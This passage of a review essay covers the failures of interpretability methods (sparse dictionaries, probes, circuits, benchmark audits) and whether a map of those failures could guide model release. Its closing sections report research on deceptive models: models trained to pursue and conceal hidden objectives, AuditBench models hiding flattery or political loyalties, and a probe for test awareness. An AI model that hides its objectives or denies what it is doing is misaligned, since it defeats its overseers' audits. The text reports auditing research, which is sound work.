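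Training can also change a soft-frozen direction substantially. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6. A random direction in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically has a cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02, with any given feature, while a soft-frozen one can reach about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. A small learned part is apparently enough for a good score, which is a problem for the test even if the directions aren't effectively random.

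The nearly equal editing scores come from one site. At the other two, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between about 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. Across all three sites, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on detection in 21 and on editing in 20. Each dictionary had only three runs, so the comparisons that missed significance are weak evidence that the dictionaries perform equally well.

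Trained dictionaries easily outperform fully random ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a dictionary with entirely random weights and about as many active latents as a trained one for Gemma-2-2B. The random dictionary did worse on all six benchmarks he tried. It scored 0.29 against the trained one's 0.70 on the part of the editing benchmark he used, and 0.69 against 0.79 on automated interpretability.

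Chanin also shuffled the trained dictionary's written directions, so that each latent fired at the right times but wrote another latent's direction. The editing score fell to 0.29, but the scores for automated interpretability and two detection benchmarks stayed the same within noise, because those tests never use the written directions. Those three scores are therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found the network's directions.

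### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on synthetic data, where they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, about 20 active at a time, to match the data's size and sparsity. The BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. Two other designs also recovered almost none of them.

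Any 20 latents span at most 20 of the 100 dimensions, but there are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 latents from 3,200. For most activations, some of those sets will approximate the activation fairly closely, whether or not their directions are the true ones.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active features at every token leaves less room for alternative solutions. This result on synthetic data may not carry over to language models. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2, TopK varied most between runs. On Gemma, the frozen versions of TopK were also competitive with the trained one.

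When the features differed widely in frequency, as they do in language, all four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. In this setup, a reconstruction score is very weak evidence of how well a dictionary recovers rare features. The exact recovery rates depend on the data. Chanin's synthetic features form hierarchies, and his dictionaries have room for only a quarter of them, yet the average cosine between latents and the true directions matched to them was between 0.56 and 0.79.

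### An audit of the benchmarks

Developers of new dictionary designs usually compare them on SAEBench, a suite of such scores. Chanin, who also led the work on absorption, tested whether the suite reliably distinguishes better dictionaries from worse ones. He first scored one dictionary five times with different random seeds. Scores on the most stable benchmark, which uses the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, varied by about 0.2%. Another benchmark removes the ten latents most important to one class and checks whether the other classes are unaffected. Its scores averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

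If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two single scores has standard deviation s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so a 95% test multiplies s√2 by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, and two dictionaries' scores must differ by about 3.9s to pass it. This threshold is 0.008 or less for the 113 tasks and 0.086 for one version of the Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark.

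Even a metric with low noise can fail to distinguish dictionary designs if the dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. Chanin trained four variants of a nested dictionary three times each and scored them at ten points during training. Only 7 of 34 metric settings showed differences between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other settings, a different variant scored best for each of the three training seeds. The benchmarks gave more consistent results for dictionaries with very different designs, but most published improvements are small changes to an existing design.

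Spurious Correlation Removal did worst when tested against known answers. It trains a probe on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a version for synthetic data and included a perfect dictionary, whose latents matched the true directions and fired exactly when they should. At the standard setting, the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. One possible reason is that the test removes ten latents, but a perfect dictionary uses only one or two to represent the unwanted property, so the test also removes several unrelated latents.

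When the test removed 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On Gemma, the 500-latent score also fell during training. Detection scores followed true quality reasonably well, but they stopped improving long before the dictionaries were perfect. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or editing this way, because the synthetic features have no descriptions and there is no language model to edit.

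### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will come out positive even when there is no real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialised BERT and finds activations that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% significance level.

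A standard correction removes that kind of false alarm. It doesn't help when the effect is large and a random network has it too. For this case, the paper proposes to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and compute

p = (1 + r)/(B + 1)

where r is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one. If the real network beats 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

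The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. At every layer, sentiment probes on trained BERT did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The average activation of a random network presumably still depends on which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" is informative on its own. Part-of-speech probes did better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The third task was predicting the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations, using random networks that kept the trained token vectors. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the trained layers clearly beat the random ones only towards the end of the model.

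BERT's other layers may still contain part-of-speech information despite the part-of-speech result. Much of that information is already in the token vectors and survives random layers, and the trained network may well use it. A failed control removes a reason for believing an explanation, but the explanation can still be true. For example, a latent may fire on "Paris" even if a random network would produce an equally good "Paris" latent.

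Passing a control is also limited evidence, because it rules out only one alternative. Trained dictionaries easily beat Chanin's fully random one, but every dictionary he and his colleagues had tested for absorption showed it. A network with random weights is a weak control for claims about what the layers compute, because a trained network may beat it just by having good token vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore argues for treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions q the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure an error D. An explanation e then has an expected error

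L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where the average is over the chosen questions. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs after a certain ablation. The researcher reports how large the error of the best explanation is, how much the result varies between seeds and datasets, which random alternatives it beats, and which other explanations fit equally well. Much of this is cheap, because many controls reuse saved activations or need no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses and not to test them.

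Several circuits can fit equally well, as in the exclusive-or network described earlier. In a smaller example from the paper, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the one with both units, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between the other two.

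We can distinguish the candidate circuits with a new intervention. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B eliminates the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both units. Until someone runs these tests, we can report only that either unit is sufficient. In a large network, where backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

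## Do the failures sort into distinct causes?

The remedy for a bad explanation depends on what made it bad. A second training run can expose an arbitrary latent, but not an absorbed one, because absorption recurs in every run. More interventions can separate two redundant circuits, but they won't help a linear probe read a nonlinear feature. A taxonomy that linked symptoms to causes would therefore be useful, and several reviews from 2025 and 2026 offer partial ones.

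### Existing classifications

Sharkey and colleagues list eight limitations of sparse dictionaries:

1. Their reconstruction errors are too large.
2. They are expensive to train for large models.
3. They assume that features are linear.
4. Sparsity is a poor stand-in for interpretability.
5. A list of directions leaves out how the directions are arranged.
6. It is unclear how to apply them to representations spread over attention heads or layers.
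7. They describe activations, not the mechanisms that produce them.
8. Their latents may not include the concept that a user needs.

This is a good list of warnings, but it mixes causes with symptoms. Reconstruction error is a symptom, and non-linear features, too few latents or dense structure could each contribute to it. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, GPT-4 ran on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents and predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. A missing concept also has several possible causes. Dictionaries trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chats have one, so the training data caused that gap. In other cases the dictionary may be too small, or the model may not divide up the subject as the user does.

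Shi and colleagues come closer to a list of causes. They name five assumptions behind dictionaries and say what fails when each is false.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Features are linear | There is no direction to find | Weak, since the known circles lie in ordinary planes |
| Each feature has one dimension | Several latents cover pieces of one feature | Circles of days and months, and the curve of character counts |
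| Few features are active at once | Dense structure stays in the residual | Indirect, from how the error changes with dictionary width |
| Each feature belongs to one layer | The dictionary sees only part of it | Suggestive, since some latents write strongly to most layers |
| Only one dictionary fits | Latents split, absorb, merge or change with the seed | Proofs for simple cases and retrained dictionaries |

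The onion representations in small recurrent networks would strengthen the first row. The last row combines two problems that need different remedies. When latents change with the seed, several dictionaries score almost equally well on the objective, but in the proof of absorption the wrong dictionary scores clearly better than the right one.

Both lists are about dictionaries. Neither covers a probe that memorises its labels or a circuit that omits backup heads, although both reviews discuss probes and circuits elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add dead and duplicate latents. They also list the assumptions behind attribution graphs, which are that attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed and that a sparse sum can approximate MLPs.

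*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures by the statistical mistake involved. In estimation error, the result varies with the seed or the data. In misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. In non-identifiability, incompatible explanations fit equally well. In claim mismatch, the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about. The paper distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. The first is that probes and dictionaries often permit too many explanations, and the remedy is to permit fewer. The second, which mainly affects circuits, is that a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient, and the remedy is to intervene in more ways. The scheme covers every method, but it gives little guidance on where in the network to look, because curved features, dense residuals and frozen attention all count as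 misspecification.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, concentrate on claim mismatch. Researchers usually want a dictionary to give a unique set of concepts, but their evidence is a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well. Other reviews classify the methods instead of the failures. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort methods by the part of the network studied, the task, and whether the researcher intervenes. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists the limitations of each technique without asking which of them share a cause.

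### Causes against methods

None of these classifications cross-tabulates causes and methods. The table below is our own synthesis, using the seven causes from the earlier sections. Each cell gives one documented failure, or a dash where those sections contain no clear case.

| Cause | Probing | Circuits | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | In Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder, linear readouts missed 4,073 words that a ReLU recovered | When an attention head had too little room for two variables, Lee and colleagues' method got their dimensions wrong | On synthetic data, one of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries explained 67% of the variance but found 3 of 3,200 directions |
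| Distributed computation | – | Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, as Wang and colleagues found | Jermyn and colleagues needed two to four times as many active features when each could use only one head |
| Features that are not single directions | Ordinary probes could not read the sequences in Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks | Swapping linear subspaces changed 0% of the chosen tokens in the smallest of those networks | Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary cut one curve of character counts into ten latents |
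| Attention routing | – | Kamath and colleagues' graphs traced "Yes" and "No" about a banana's colour to the same generic latents | He and colleagues' replacement for attention layers got worse when they simplified how its heads choose positions |
| Training-objective artefacts | Least-squares probes in *Pretty Linear Liars* predicted well, but editing along their directions did nothing | A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained to change the answer worked through a dormant pathway | Chanin and colleagues' latent for "starts with S" does not fire on "short" |
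| Lack of a unique answer | Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions from BERT before linear probes stopped finding phrase starts | Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that compute the same logical function in one network | Only 30% of Paulo and Belrose's latents for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in a second run |
| Weak tests | Hewitt and Liang's larger probe scored 92.8% on arbitrary labels | Miller and colleagues raised the name-copying circuit's score from 87% to well over 100% by changing the ablation | Shuffling a dictionary's written directions left three of Chanin's benchmark scores unchanged |

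Both empty cells are in the probing column. A probe reads activations at one place and doesn't show how the information got there, so attention routing can't make its result false.

One result comes close to filling the other empty cell. In a 2023 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and others restricted probes to a few neurons and found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may spread French detection over more neurons, or it may rely less on detecting French. Ablating one neuron can't distinguish these explanations.

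All three cases in the superposition row come from artificial settings in which the researchers knew the features or variables in advance. This is because attributing a failure to superposition requires showing that there were more features than dimensions, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. The row for weak tests is much easier to fill with evidence from real models, because a random control doesn't require such a list.

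### Do the causes exclude each other?

The proof of absorption uses two perpendicular directions in a space with room for both, so absorption doesn't need superposition. Superposition can, however, produce other failures in the table. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) has at least two descriptions:

2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1)

1·(1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2

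Both descriptions use two latents, so a dictionary that only limits the number of active latents can return either, and the failure counts as a lack of a unique answer. A dictionary that penalises total strength selects the second description, with a total of 2.41 instead of 3, even if the network built the activation the first way. The failure then counts as an artefact of the objective. The same overlap between directions can therefore put a failure in any of three rows, depending on the dictionary's design and on whether we name the underlying or the immediate cause.

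The boundaries between some failures are a matter of degree. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as one problem, measured by how much of a feature leaks into a latent that should not carry it. A value of 0 means one latent carries the whole feature, values between 0 and 1 mean partial absorption, and 1 covers both full absorption and a complete split. The paper derives a single training condition meant to prevent both. If it works, there is little practical reason to treat them as separate failures.

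A residual can also have several causes at once. Engels and colleagues model it as a sum of features that the dictionary hasn't learned, dense structure that no sparse dictionary would capture, and errors that the dictionary introduces. To estimate each part, they assume that a linear map of the activation can't predict the introduced errors. Shi and colleagues point out that if it can predict them, some will be counted as dense structure.

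Another experiment in their review shows what unstructured activations would look like. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on random Gaussian vectors and on GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell roughly as the width to the power −0.04 on the random vectors and −0.26 on the activations. Ignoring any error that remains at every width, doubling the number of latents cuts the error by about 3% on the random vectors and 16% on the activations. A residual that hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows may therefore contain something close to noise. But the error could also shrink slowly because a curved feature needs ever more latents, so the trend alone doesn't identify the cause.

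Removing one cause can make another worse. Braun and colleagues, also in that review, compared ordinary dictionaries with ones trained to preserve the model's output. In one case, the ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for a cluster around a high-variance direction whose ablation barely changed the output. A dictionary trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two. Dictionaries trained to preserve only the output learned different latents with different seeds. Training on the output alone stopped rewarding irrelevant variance, but it allowed more dictionaries to fit equally well.

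### Three reasons for a silent latent

Even when causes overlap, a good experiment can sometimes show which one matters in a given case. Suppose a latent's direction closely matches a feature, but the latent doesn't fire when the feature is present. One possible cause is absorption by a more specific latent, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes two others.

The first involves features that share a dimension and point in opposite directions, as in the smallest example of superposition. One dictionary direction then matches both features, with opposite signs. Latents can't have negative strength, so that direction's latent fires for one feature and never for the other. Better training doesn't remove this problem.

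The second cause is competition between latents. In a TopK dictionary, a latent can point in nearly the right direction and still repeatedly rank just below the top k. One latent's direction had a cosine of 0.924 with its feature, but whether it worked depended on which build of a numerical library ran the same analysis. The latent was so close to the cutoff that rounding determined whether it fired.

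Different tests can identify these causes. We can detect opposite features before any intervention by comparing the dictionary with the feature directions. This requires known features, so in a language model it works only for properties someone has already thought to probe. Competition appears as instability, and letting a few more latents fire should bring the missing one back. To test for absorption, a researcher can ablate the more specific latent and see whether the model loses the general property, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

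### A sequence of tests

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a routine for making this kind of diagnosis on latents and their automatic descriptions. A researcher first compares pairs of similar latents to see whether they split one concept arbitrarily. The researcher then checks whether descriptions from three language models fit the passages that activate a latent. If they don't, either the latent fires on unrelated passages, or the descriptions miss a spelling pattern or context that the passages share. People label a small sample, and a classifier extends the labels to the rest. In a case study, three experts used the system on 16,384 latents.

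The order makes sense because studying one latent at a time can't reveal an arbitrary split. But all the categories concern when latents fire and how well words describe that firing, so a latent can pass every stage and still have no effect on the network's output.

A broader sequence has to include interventions. It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can show the evidence to be worthless:

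1. Run a random control. Repeat the analysis with random weights, directions or labels, depending on the claim. If the control scores as well, the score can't support the claim, and later steps need a different measure.
2. Train again with a second seed. If the latents change, several answers fit about equally well. If they stay the same, they may be right, or both runs may have made the same mistake.
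3. Train a wider dictionary. Merged features should separate and some missing ones should appear. Absorption and arbitrary splitting tend to get worse, while dense structure should mostly stay in the residual.
4. Ablate the suspected parts separately and then together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the parts are redundant.
5. Patch several dimensions at once. If a whole plane changes the behaviour as predicted and no single direction does, the feature probably has more than one dimension. If no linear patch works, the next candidate is a non-linear edit based on a specific hypothesis.

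None of these steps tests attention routing. A researcher could test it by running the same intervention with the attention patterns frozen and then with them free to change. A large difference would mean the intervention works partly by changing where heads attend. The results of the last step also need careful interpretation, because a patch can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and a larger subspace gives it more ways to do so.

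We can try the sequence on a case from *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), in which some latents that are active on a prompt become inactive when an adjective is added, although the noun is still there. Interference from the adjective's direction is one possible explanation, but according to the paper, interference alone is unlikely to account for the size and pattern of the losses. Absorption is another possible explanation, but if it were the main cause, nested dictionaries should lose latents at a clearly different rate from other designs, and they don't. This is fairly strong evidence against absorption as the main cause, since Shi and colleagues report that nesting cut absorption of first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma-2-2B. Absorption could still be a partial cause.

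For the random control, we could add random vectors of the same length as the change the adjective causes. If just as many latents become inactive, they were close to their thresholds and the adjective's meaning is irrelevant. We would also train with a second seed and check whether the lost latents have the same meanings as in the first run. If the second run keeps a latent for the same property active, the loss depends on the arbitrary choice of seed.

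If absorption matters, a wider dictionary should lose more latents, because it has more specific latents to take over. Competition could also cause losses. An adjective adds properties that need their own latents, and when only a limited number can fire at once, these could displace a latent that barely qualified. Letting more latents fire at once, while keeping the dictionary the same width, would test for this.

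The interventions test whether the information about the noun has disappeared or moved. We would ablate the latents that the adjective activates, separately and together, and ask the model questions that depend on the noun. If its answers get worse only when we ablate several latents together, those latents share the lost latent's role. We would also copy the activations in the subspace spanned by the lost and new latents from the plain prompt into the prompt with the adjective. If answers about the noun stay the same, the model probably already had the information it needed, and the dictionary represented it with different latents.

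If the answers change, it may be correct for the latent not to fire. For example, a latent for weapons should stop firing when "gun" becomes "toy gun". The result could also differ between adjectives, in which case "lost latents" would cover several phenomena with the same symptom. The sequence can reveal such a mixture, but it can't assign a loss to a single cause if several contribute to it.

### Properties of networks or assumptions of methods?

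Some of these difficulties come from treating properties of the network as causes of failure. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve. A linear probe can still recover the count, but the curve causes trouble for a dictionary, which is built on the assumption that each feature has its own direction. The failure comes from the mismatch between the curve and that assumption, rather than from the curve alone.

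This suggests listing violated assumptions instead. Shi and colleagues do so for dictionaries, and Lin and Liu show that the approach works for other methods too. They say that researchers who use a probe followed by an ablation assume that the information sits in a small part of the network, that the ablation removes all of it, and that the change in behaviour reflects the concept in question. If the ablation has no effect, any of these assumptions could be false. Researchers who match an algorithm to a network by swapping activations assume, among other things, that the optimiser found a real correspondence rather than an accidental one.

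The categories in a list of assumptions don't need to be exclusive, since one explanation can violate several assumptions. Researchers can also use the list to decide what to check before they know what the network is like. The gaps in the probing column make sense too, because a method that assumes nothing about attention routing can't fail because of a false assumption about it.

Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers offers a little evidence that discussing specific assumptions changes what researchers write. They counted the papers that presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions involved. By their stricter rule, all six dictionary papers did this, but only two of the seven activation-patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to published work on patching illusions, though the samples are very small.

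But a list of assumptions doesn't describe what is in the network, and some remedies depend on that. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its dictionary and forces the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular, which makes the description of each activation unique. Researchers would try this only if they already suspected that overlapping directions were the problem. The assumptions may be more useful for choosing an audit method, but designing a new method or a more readable network also requires knowing about the properties that violate them.

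Assumptions can also be hard to test with the data available. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them, and more data of the same kind won't show that the assumption has failed.

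A deeper objection to both kinds of list is that superposition, absorption and the assumptions behind dictionaries are all defined in terms of features. Sharkey and colleagues say that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They add that confused concepts can still be useful in practice, which is true, but less reassuring when we need the concept to decide whether a method made a mistake.

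Merged latents show why it is difficult to sort failures by cause. A researcher who counts two features will treat a latent that blends them as an error. But Shi and colleagues point out that the network may merge them too. The latent would then describe the network correctly, even though it doesn't match the researcher's list.

The objection matters less for distributed computation, attention routing, the lack of a unique answer and weak tests, because these causes can be stated in terms of components, positions, training runs and scores. For example, a circuit that omits backup heads gives wrong predictions about ablations regardless of what a feature turns out to be.

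Many of the other failures can also be restated as wrong predictions. For example, the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", which contradicts its description however we define a feature. But we need a definition to say whether superposition caused the failure, because that requires counting the features.

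## Could a map of these failures show, before release, where a model is not understood?

A list of causes of failure, such as absorbed latents and circuits that omit backup heads, doesn't show which explanations of a particular model have those faults. To decide whether to release the model, a developer would need something closer to a map. It would have to locate failures by layer, behaviour or kind of input, and include a measure of how much of the model researchers have explained. It would also have to predict where explanations will fail on cases nobody has examined, because auditors may study a few hundred prompts while users send millions.

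Researchers already have parts of this map. Each row of the table lists a place where an explanation failed and a claim that auditors should therefore avoid.

| Model and place | What researchers found | Claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, scrambled requests for malware | Ameisen and colleagues found almost only error nodes on the scrambled words | "We know how the model recognises these requests" |
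| Claude 3.5 Haiku, questions about a banana's colour | Kamath and colleagues got similar graphs for "Yes" and "No" when attention was frozen | "The graph explains the answer" |
| Gemma-2-2B, after layer 17 | Chanin and colleagues' test for absorption stops working | "The first-letter latents have no gaps here" |
| A model trained to promote a cloud provider, free-tier users | Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 2% of false denials | "The probe is silent, so the answer is honest" |

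These entries come from different models and methods, and researchers found each one by studying a single case closely. A usable map would cover one model, and software would have to fill in most of it.

### A percentage of what?

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the claim "we have explained 60% of its features" has no clear meaning. Ecologists have a similar problem counting fish in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them, release them and catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the lake holds about 100 × 100/20 = 500 fish.

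We could try this on the two dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B. Each had about 131,000 latents, and 30% had a counterpart in the other run, which gives 131,000/0.3, or roughly 437,000 features. But this estimate is reliable only if every feature is equally easy to find and every latent is a real feature. Common features tend to turn up in both runs, which lowers the estimate, while latents that divide up a curve or a plane arbitrarily often match nothing in the other run, which raises it. We don't know which error is larger, so the true number could be above or below 437,000.

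Researchers can instead measure how well the model works when it runs on a dictionary's reconstructions, but the result depends heavily on the scale used to report it. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, but is 2.2 on reconstructions and 12 with the activations set to zero. The dictionary then "recovers" (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2) = 98% of the loss. If loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, a 10% higher loss corresponds to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times less compute. The dictionary that recovers 98% of the loss therefore leaves a model as good as one trained with 15% of the compute.

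In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued for the second way of reporting. He added that a dictionary capturing only half of the features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit. His estimates were for one dictionary at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several dictionaries. Leo Gao, who has trained very large dictionaries at OpenAI, agreed that the percentages based on zeroed activations are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, which makes the conversion to compute uncertain.

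The lack of a denominator also makes public disagreements hard to settle. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory nonprofit, responded that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both could be right, because Cammarata counts neurons that have a readable role, and a researcher could describe every neuron without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token.

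### Measures that don't count features

The share of influence that passes through error nodes avoids the counting problem. Software can compute it for any prompt, so an auditor could run thousands of prompts of each kind and rank the kinds by how much of the computation the dictionary misses. Each error node belongs to a layer and a token, so the auditor could also see where the misses occur. Some of the error is predictable, since Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones.

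However, a wrong or misdescribed latent counts as explained. A high unexplained share is therefore good evidence that researchers don't understand a computation, but a low one is only weak evidence that they do. The measure is still useful for a map of what is not understood, because such a map relies mainly on high shares.

Predicting the effects of interventions is a harder test, because a wrong description tends to produce a wrong prediction. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs predicted these effects fairly well over one layer and less well over several. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in a note from Anthropic's interpretability team that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

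The same test can check the map. Suppose a map marks half of the kinds of prompt as understood. Researchers take new prompts of every kind, write down what they expect an intervention to do, and then run it. If their forecasts are right 90% of the time in the marked half and 50% of the time elsewhere, the map is informative. If they are right 70% of the time in both halves, the marks don't show where forecasts are more reliable, even though the explanations predict equally well on average.

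Sampling can't establish much about rare failures. If 300 random tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million tests without a failure. Either result applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

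A proof covers every input in its scope, including inputs nobody sampled. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs to measure how good an explanation of a model is. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy, and tested them on networks from 151 random seeds.

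A network that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Suppose we also know that one attention head reads mostly from the largest number and copies it. The head's scores depend on the last number, which supplies the query, and on each number it could read from. We can therefore compare every pair of candidates for every possible last number in 64³ = 262,144 checks, then assume the worst case for the remaining numbers. This proof is much shorter, but it might guarantee only 90% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

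The proof's length thus reflects how much the explanation compresses the network, and the gap between 90% and 99.9% reflects what the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more mechanistic understanding and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Suppose an explanation ignores 20 terms, each of which can change the output by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.45 at most, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 2.0. If the right answer leads by 1, the network is almost always correct, but the proof can't guarantee it.

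*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later used the method to judge competing explanations of small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The paper's own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from previous papers gave no useful bound, which suggests they had left out something important. This is close to what a map should do, but the networks are tiny and every question they answer has a known right answer, while nobody has a formal definition of a harmless reply.

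The Alignment Research Center is trying to get some of the same benefit from estimates instead of proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for procedure that detects structure as training adds it to a model, then uses that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without needing any sample in which the model fails. Developers could then train the model to lower this estimate.

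Suppose a harmful action requires 20 conditions, each of which holds half the time. If they are independent, the probability of the action is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, which we can calculate without running millions of tests. But if the conditions come in ten pairs that always agree, the probability is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Missing the pairing would make the estimate about a thousand times too low, so estimates like this still depend on knowing where our understanding is incomplete.

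### Auditing games

Researchers can hide a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it, instead of measuring how much of the network is explained. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the 47 trained behaviors.

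Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This shows that deep access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data too. The documents also described the biases in plain words, so auditors could find them by searching the data. A problem that arose by accident might not be described anywhere.

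*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties, which the models don't reveal when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools. The agent did best with tools that use other models to generate varied prompts. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but some tools that performed well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

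How a behaviour was trained into a model also mattered a great deal. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and additional training not to confess made models harder to audit. The 2025 game relied partly on invented documents, so its success rate may be higher than auditors would achieve on other kinds of problem.

Because researchers know how many problems they planted in a benchmark like this, they can calculate what fraction a method finds. An auditor could then record on the map that the method finds, say, 70% of one kind of problem and 20% of another. But researchers can't tell from the benchmark whether the planted problems resemble those that ordinary training produces.

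### What interpretability has contributed before release

Anthropic reports interpretability results in its system cards, which describe its tests of new models. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses several from the Claude Mythos Preview card. In one, Anthropic trained a linear probe to detect whether the model was treating a situation as a test. The probe indicated this in 8 to 17% of cases. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding representations, the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. As the blog points out, nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's awareness of being tested or all of it, so how a fully unaware model would behave remains unknown.

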